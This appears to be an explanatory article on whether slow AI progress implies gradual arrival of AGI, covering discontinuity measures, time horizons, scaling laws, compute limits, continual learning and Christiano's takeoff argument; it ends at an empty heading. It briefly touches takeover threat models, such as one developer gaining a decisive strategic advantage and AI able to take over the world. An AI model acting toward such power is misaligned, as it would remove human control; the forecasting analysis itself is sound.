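# Slow progress toward AGI, gradual deployment and surprise events

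## What "slow", "gradual" and "sudden" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when developers will build it and how abruptly it will arrive. Some argue that technical obstacles will slow frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and that powerful systems will therefore arrive gradually. But slow progress does not, by definition, come in small steps. A technology can improve slowly for decades and then jump, or improve quickly without any jumps.

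### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. A trained model can also use extra computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

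The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computation used when the model is run. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5 but which outperformed that larger model because of its post-training. This matters for forecasts of slow progress because an obstacle can block one route to improvement and leave the others open.

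### Why definitions of AGI differ

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's o3 model, sorts definitions of AGI into three groups. One group defines AGI by its effects on the world. An example is OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay objects that no laboratory test could show whether a system meets this definition, because that also depends on laws and institutions. However capable an AI system is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on people.

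Other definitions depend on internal properties that are hard to observe, such as whether a system understands causes or picks up new skills as people do. The most common kind depends on behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks (standardised sets of test problems). For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines human-machine parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, but a system could pass such exams and still fail at ordinary work.

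In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to the size of the effect on society, because they think AI could have very large effects without reaching human-level cognition. The choice of definition affects whether AGI's arrival counts as sudden. The same series of models could reach AGI on a particular day by a benchmark definition and over several decades by an economic one.

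### Rate and smoothness

Progress is slow when the rate of improvement is low. It is gradual when improvement comes in small steps that stay close to the earlier trend, whether that trend is flat or steep. The two properties vary independently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected historical technology trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which includes examples of every combination.

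Chess programs improved slowly and gradually, if more than three decades counts as slow. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. Superconductors improved slowly and then suddenly. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a newly discovered compound put it 140 years ahead of the trend. Telecommunications improved quickly but gradually. Capacity grew by many orders of magnitude between the telegraph lines of 1840 and the optical fibre of 2015, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The altitude record for man-made objects rose both quickly and suddenly. A shell from the German Paris gun reached 42 kilometres in 1918, V-2 rockets reached 85 kilometres in 1942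 and 175 in 1944, and a set of metal pellets reached 864,000 kilometres in 1957. Each of these records was between 11 and 227 years ahead of the previous trend.

Writers on AI have often treated the two properties as one. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it the "takeoff", and many of them have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because at every stage existing AI helps to build the next. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one next to it. The comparison comes from a discussion of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts gradual but very fast progress. He expects about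 three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* has the same ambiguity. It says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as a point along a series of increasingly useful systems. When OpenAI held the earlier view, it initially withheld GPT-2 out of outsized caution; it now releases systems one after another to learn from each and let society adapt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a critic of the company's plans, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the statement leaves the expected pace of development confusing. The complaint is fair as it applies to the word "continuous", since a continuous path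 to AGI could take three years or forty.

The same discussions often include a third quantity, "timelines", meaning the date when AGI first arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing a two-by-two grid in which AGI arrives early or late and the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. The grid has no axis for smoothness, so the essay's addition of "continuous" is a guess at what he means.

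### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating past progress. The size of a discontinuity is how many years earlier the measure reached its new level than it would have on the previous trend.

Suppose an index of capability stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. One year later a new system scores 140. The trend would have got there in year four, so the jump is worth three years. The same sum in general form is

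$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past rate}} - \text{years elapsed} = \frac{140 - 100}{10} - 1 = 3.$$

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. The three-year jump in the example is too small to count as moderate. So is the best chess programs' jump in 2007, which equaled a little over five years of progress, although it is easy to see on a chart.

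When jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, the same advance counts as a larger discontinuity if the earlier trend was slower. If the index had been rising by only 1 point a year, the same score of 140 would have been a jump of 39 years. This is some reason to be cautious about inferring gradual progress from slow progress.

Conversely, a jump after a stall may not count as a discontinuity. If the index stays at 100 for four years and then reaches 140, the formula gives 40/10 − 4 = 0. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explicitly accepts this result, stating that a century without progress followed by all the expected progress at once is not a discontinuity. People who had grown used to the stall would still find the jump abrupt.

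The size of a jump also depends on a judgement about the shape of the earlier trend. If the index had been growing by 10% a year instead of by 10 points, the trend would have reached 140 after about three and a half years, and the jump would shrink to two and a half years. The assumed shape can matter far more in real cases. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper, hyperbolic one. The size of a jump also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

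Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a related argument from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that progress can look smooth in retrospect, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it did not look smooth to those living through it. Finding that a curve was continuous is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have used it to predict what came next.

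### What a jump would make more likely

AI Impacts links a discontinuity on the path to AGI to three outcomes: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate its rivals), a single important deployment event, and other very sudden and surprising events. It adds that the first two arguably require a large discontinuity.

When every advance is small, a decisive advantage is unlikely because the leader's rivals have something nearly as good, and together they can usually resist the leader. AI Impacts makes a similar point about deployment with the example of audio software. Someone who writes a better audio player can copy it onto every computer in the world, but on each machine it only replaces a slightly worse player. Likewise, if systems just short of AGI were already at work throughout the economy, switching on the first AGI would be one more upgrade. The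 first AGI would lack a nearly equal predecessor only if it came from a large jump in progress.

"Arguably" is the right word, though, because a company or country whose small steps come a little faster than everyone else's could build a commanding lead over several years without any jump in the measure.

Surprising events have no such requirement, because surprise depends on what observers expected. A smoothly rising capability can cross a threshold in the world around it. In another of AI Impacts' examples, boats improve little by little until one day they can reach the next island. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds cause many jumps in economic value, because people who anticipate a large payoff spend heavily to reach it, and the cost offsets much of the gain. But this argument applies only to thresholds that people anticipate. If they don't foresee a threshold, they don't spend money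 to reach it, and the people it affects have no warning.

### Two measures of AI capability

Any claim that AI is improving slowly or smoothly needs a scale, and two have become common. The first is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, devised it. METR has people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. The model then tries every task about eight times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

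$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each model, and the 50% horizon is the time *t* at which *a* equals *b* log *t*.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, so a model with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work unattended for four hours. When it succeeds, it is usually much faster than a person. The task lengths are also probably too high, because METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human testers have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

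The estimates are also rough. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. With an interval that wide, a moderate jump by a single model or a moderate slowdown could easily go undetected.

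The second scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Developers rarely run every model on the same tests, but the ECI can be used to compare models whose results overlap only in part. An ECI score is harder to interpret than a time horizon, because a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to any particular task or number of hours and can be judged only against the index's past values.

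### From obstacle to event

Both scales measure models under test, several steps away from anything the public would notice. A research obstacle affects capability, capability limits what a developer can release, release makes adoption possible, and adoption changes what can happen in the world. The rate and smoothness of progress can change at each step.

Overhang is the main complication in how removing an obstacle leads to new capabilities. It is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that developers could exploit quickly once an obstacle is removed. The public can also see a jump that did not occur in research if developers hold models back and then release a much better one.

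Adoption usually makes the effects of a jump in capability more gradual. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through society, and forecasts the same for AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the opposite possibility, in which AI improves slowly for a long time with hardly any effect on output, until it is close to transforming the economy and the effect arrives almost all at once. This might not meet Paul Christiano's well-known definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

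Events can also happen before a model is released and adopted. Developers first use new models inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, and a model can cause serious trouble at that stage.

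## The technical obstacles frontier developers face

Researchers who expect AGI to take a long time usually point to one or more of five obstacles. Developers may run short of text and gain less from each round of pretraining. Reinforcement learning may be too inefficient to make up for this. Chips, memory, power and money may also run short. Models do not learn lasting lessons from use, and they remain unreliable on long, messy work. Some also argue that scaling current methods will never produce AGI.

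Most of these arguments took their present form between 2022 and 2025. Developers have since overcome some, but not all, of the barriers critics named.

### Text data and returns to pretraining

During pretraining, developers track the "loss", which measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computation *C* used in training, provided that the model and its data grow too:

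$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Using a hundred times the computation cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times the computation. Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law itself, so a developer that sees them has not necessarily reached the limit of scaling.

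The scaling law also holds only if developers have fresh text to train on. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can then repeat old text, buy private text or generate more with models, but a model learns less from the same text each time it is repeated.

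By late 2024 many people thought the slowdown had begun. Understanding AI's December article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays press reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports, saying that Anthropic's largest new model had scaled as expected but that Anthropic kept it in-house and used it to improve a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

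OpenAI published much better evidence in November 2026. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal scores for "log-perplexity", another name for the loss. The scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

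The improvement was uneven. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore roughly right about OpenAI at the time, though wrong if they expected the stall to last. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI doing some of the research.

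Kaplan's exponent implies that this improvement, from 0.91 to 0.76, would once have taken roughly (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or 37, times as much effective computation, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a score of 0.68 to 0.70, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take another factor of about seven. The exponent comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code, so these figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

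Better training methods may supply much of the increase in effective computing power. The start-up Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its training recipe needs less than a tenth of the computation used to train the leading openly available base models. This is the company's account of its own work, but a gain that large would be equivalent to having ten times as many chips.

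OpenAI's curve may be misleading. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but agrees that it is possible because the test sample is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. The new scheme's larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some real progress. The change could not explain the later improvement, since Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens and data and scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

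A low score also does not guarantee useful behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers said that a model can predict text well without being accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know the lowest loss a model can reach. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach that limit, while each small gain comes to represent a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a plateau in loss will be poor evidence that capability has stopped improving.

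### Returns to reinforcement learning

If OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and late 2025, most of its progress in that time must have come from post-training. Ord argued in two 2025 essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that relying on post-training would soon become very expensive.

Part of his argument concerns information. In pretraining, a model gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

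$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Ord estimated that the switch to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same complaint in an interview of October 2025, comparing the method to sucking supervision through a straw.

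Ord also thinks the early gains required unusually little extra compute. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. A developer can therefore scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total compute until it uses about as much as pretraining, after which each tenfold increase multiplies the total. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models that a developer needs about 100 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting the model use ten times more compute when it answers.

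Published scaling curves differ in shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, climbing and then levelling off at a ceiling, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only made the model reach it sooner. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) claims "long, log-linear performance improvement" for the company's own recipe, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. The two findings are compatible, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Even a log-linear curve that never levelled off would support Ord's point about cost, because each further gain of the same size would require ten times as much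 computation.

One reply to Ord is that some bits of information are more useful than others. When a model is learning to fix programs, much of what it learns from web text is irrelevant, but whether an attempted fix worked is directly relevant. Another reply uses Ord's own formula, by which each attempt yields about twelve times as much information at a 50% success rate as at 1%. A better pretrained model succeeds more often on hard problems, so the recovery of pretraining in 2026 should have made reinforcement learning more efficient too.

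Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of realistic tasks with results that a computer can check, and building them still depends heavily on skilled people. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures, says that the company's AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text) have a success rate of only 29% when they build such training and testing environments.

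Ord's claim that reinforcement learning is inefficient has held up better than the inference that progress would soon slow as a result. OpenAI cut back some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, but for safety reasons, not because returns had fallen.

### Chips, memory, power and money

Steep scaling laws mean that developers need far more hardware to train better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, works through OpenAI's case with Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI. A leak suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 chips are about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would need some 800,000 of them for months. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve customers and run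 experiments.

This suggests that pretraining plateaued because OpenAI could not spare the chips, rather than because returns were failing. It also limits how quickly models can grow. To train a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. Doing so every three years would take nearly a fivefold expansion each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

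Memory is a separate constraint. A chip can work only as fast as it can fetch the model's weights, so AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory beside the processor. Three companies make most of this memory. Agents that work for hours need even more of it to hold the text they are working on.

In 2024, Epoch AI assessed the physical limits together and concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Other Epoch AI research that year found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. That growth has to stop when the next run costs more than developers can fund from revenue and investment. Computing power could then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper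 and revenue rises.

Developers increasingly need the same chips for AI research. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*. At that rate, usage would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

An episode in August 2026 shows how scarce the chips are. In the week after OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model to more secure systems, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) recorded in September that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost at once. A company with chips to spare would have had little reason to reassign them so quickly. The report calls computing power a gating factor that may become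 more important as other bottlenecks ease.

For now, rapid growth in spending is driving progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Naam reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending can no longer grow at this rate, unless more efficient methods compensate.

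### Continual learning and memory

The obstacles so far make improvement expensive. Models also lack continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skill from use. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever fits into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but when the session ends it keeps only the notes that it or the user has saved. Developers cannot simply keep training the model on each day's work, because new training tends to overwrite what the network learned before.

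The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats the lack of continual learning as the central obstacle in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compares current models to a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. No instructions would be good enough. Patel thinks human workers are valuable largely because they build up context and learn from their failures, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among his reasons for thinking AGI was about a decade away.

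Nobody has measured this gap well, but it can be roughly gauged from how much context helps people. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR uses to time its tasks. A model that starts every job as a newcomer could be at a similar disadvantage, although it reads much faster than a person and can catch up on a project in minutes.

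Patel's critics reply that saved notes, long context windows and frequent retraining can replace much of what learning on the job provides. OpenAI's experience supports them to some extent. Staff told OpenAI that agents excel at fixing problems in its private research software, which is work that should favour an experienced employee. Traffic fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. In a later internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model over a mid-career human engineer who had a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). They preferred the model even though it could not learn on the job in the way the engineer could. But OpenAI's researchers are expert users who can supply the missing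 context themselves, and they were choosing an assistant rather than a replacement.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts Patel's diagnosis but not his timeline, and treats the gap as solvable. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems still to be solved before AGI. Even so, his forecasts have moved closer. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, traces them from five to ten years away, in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026 and then to 2028 or 2029 in October. Hassabis also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, so his dates are not purely a technical judgement.

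### Reliability on long, messy work

Long tasks give a model many chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 80% of such tasks, it has to get each step right 99.8% of the time. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that real work often requires a success rate of 95% or higher. At the time, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the best model's time horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes.

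Models do worse on messy tasks. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, but real tasks often have neither. In METR's original time-horizon study of 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result. Today's models are much stronger, and models in METR's study were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones, which suggests that messiness may delay progress rather than stop it.

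Until September 2026, outsiders had little idea how models performed on real work inside a frontier developer. OpenAI then published success rates on tasks its researchers give to agents. An AI system reviews each session's records, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The published rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the figures and the method in November, and Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

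Naam calculates from these data that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. METR has not measured the newest models' horizons, so forecasters estimate them from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. Their estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times Naam's figures.

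OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check, using the midpoints of the two bands of task length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates. In October those rates were 46% and 35%, or log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of +1.39, so the task has to be about 3.4 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or 16 minutes.

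| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he uses more data and adjusts his figure upwards for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizon also lies far outside the two bands, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Even so, the last two rows show that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's claim that real-world reliability is improving much more slowly than forecasts predicted is true at 80%, but the same data show fast progress at 50%.

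One possible explanation is that a fixed share of tasks fails for reasons unrelated to length. If a tenth of the requests were impossible for anyone, the October horizon would rise from 16 to 26 minutes, which is still far below six or nine hours.

The difference in how people measure task length probably matters more. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long tasks take its own experienced researchers, rather than newcomers like METR's testers, the two scales differ by up to a factor of ten regardless of how well models perform. The remaining gap would be about three- or fourfold, which is two doublings at most. Naam accepts that this explains part of the gap, but rightly replies that the gap is too large for it to be the whole explanation. Whether the rest amounts to a few months of progress or several years depends on which success rate one uses.

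The mix of tasks has also changed. Researchers delegate harder work as models improve, which could hold the success rate down and hide progress. They may also have learned which tasks agents do well, which would push the rate up. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

Performance varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix. In the September data, people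 had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Developers and evaluators disagree about how this unreliability affects the overall pace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where agents have automated some components. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottleneck in its study of Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

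### Can current methods reach AGI at all?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of this view. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text cannot acquire a proper model of the physical world, and that its errors compound as it writes, much as they do in the 100-step task above.

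LeCun's position led him to make at least one prediction that clearly failed. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year. The argument about compounding errors is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a model never notices its mistakes. Reasoning models often check their work and go back, and agents can run a program to see whether it fails.

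François Chollet, who created a widely used neural-network library, has a different objection. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model trained on millions of similar problems may score well without being intelligent. In his ARC test, the solver has to work out the rule behind each coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. Models that relied on pretraining alone did badly on it for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, and he has since helped to build harder versions of the test. His doubts about scaling pretraining alone were reasonable. Models overcame this obstacle once developers added reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before answering.

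In mathematics, it has also become hard to doubt, as many critics did, that language models can produce new knowledge. Zvi reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models may be weaker at choosing what to work on. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers still think they judge better than their agents which ideas deserve attention, although one of them told the company that he was not at all confident this would last.

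Sceptics can answer that today's systems no longer use the methods they criticised. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools around the model rather than to scaling. He has long argued for such combinations and regards their success as a vindication. He has a point, but it also limits what readers can infer about timing from the AAAI survey. Even if most respondents were right that scaling the methods of early 2025 would not produce AGI, it could still arrive soon if developers keep adding the missing parts.

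LeCun's concern about the physical world has more support than his claims about text. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. In January 2026 METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work, and so excludes making coffee, would require competent use of a computer screen.

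AI may still catch up in areas where it is progressing slowly. In its 2025 comparison, METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, although the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about 0.6 times a year. A time horizon must double about eight times to grow from two minutes to an eight-hour working day. That would take 13 years at the self-driving rate, or a little over three years if the horizon doubled every five months.

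## Whether slow progress implies gradual progress

Even if these obstacles hold and AI capability improves slowly for the next ten years, powerful systems could still arrive suddenly. For the arrival to be gradual, someone must first build a system slightly weaker than AGI, that system must be nearly as useful as AGI, and people must have it for long enough to adjust. Slow progress helps only with the last condition, by lengthening the gap between the two systems from weeks to years. If the weaker system is nearly useless, slow progress only delays the sudden arrival.

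### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case that a weaker system will come before AGI and will matter. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. He thought this system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version.

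Christiano argued that the profit motive would close large gaps in AI capability. If investors will pay a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that would only transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. A large gap can last only if every developer and investor overlooks the money to be made by filling part of it. Christiano expected them to see AGI coming and invest heavily.

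None of this depends on progress being slow. Christiano even held that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI affects the world more before superintelligence arrives if weaker systems are already useful. Someone could accept or reject his argument whether they expect AGI in two years or in forty.

### The growth test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in 23 years.

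Most people would call 19% growth fast. As AI Impacts notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling happens when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was barely above 1. If human output also grew a little, the total more than doubled over those four years. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though AI output went from about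 1% of human output to 100% in four years and then to 300% in the next year.

If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, with the total going from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the previous four years AI would have added only about 12% to total output, so the takeoff would count as fast. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, so the test measures how steep the curve is, and a takeoff can fail it without any jump in capability.

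AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The likely cases it found are thousands of years old, such as one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Estimates of output from that long ago are little better than guesses.

### Christiano's view in 2026

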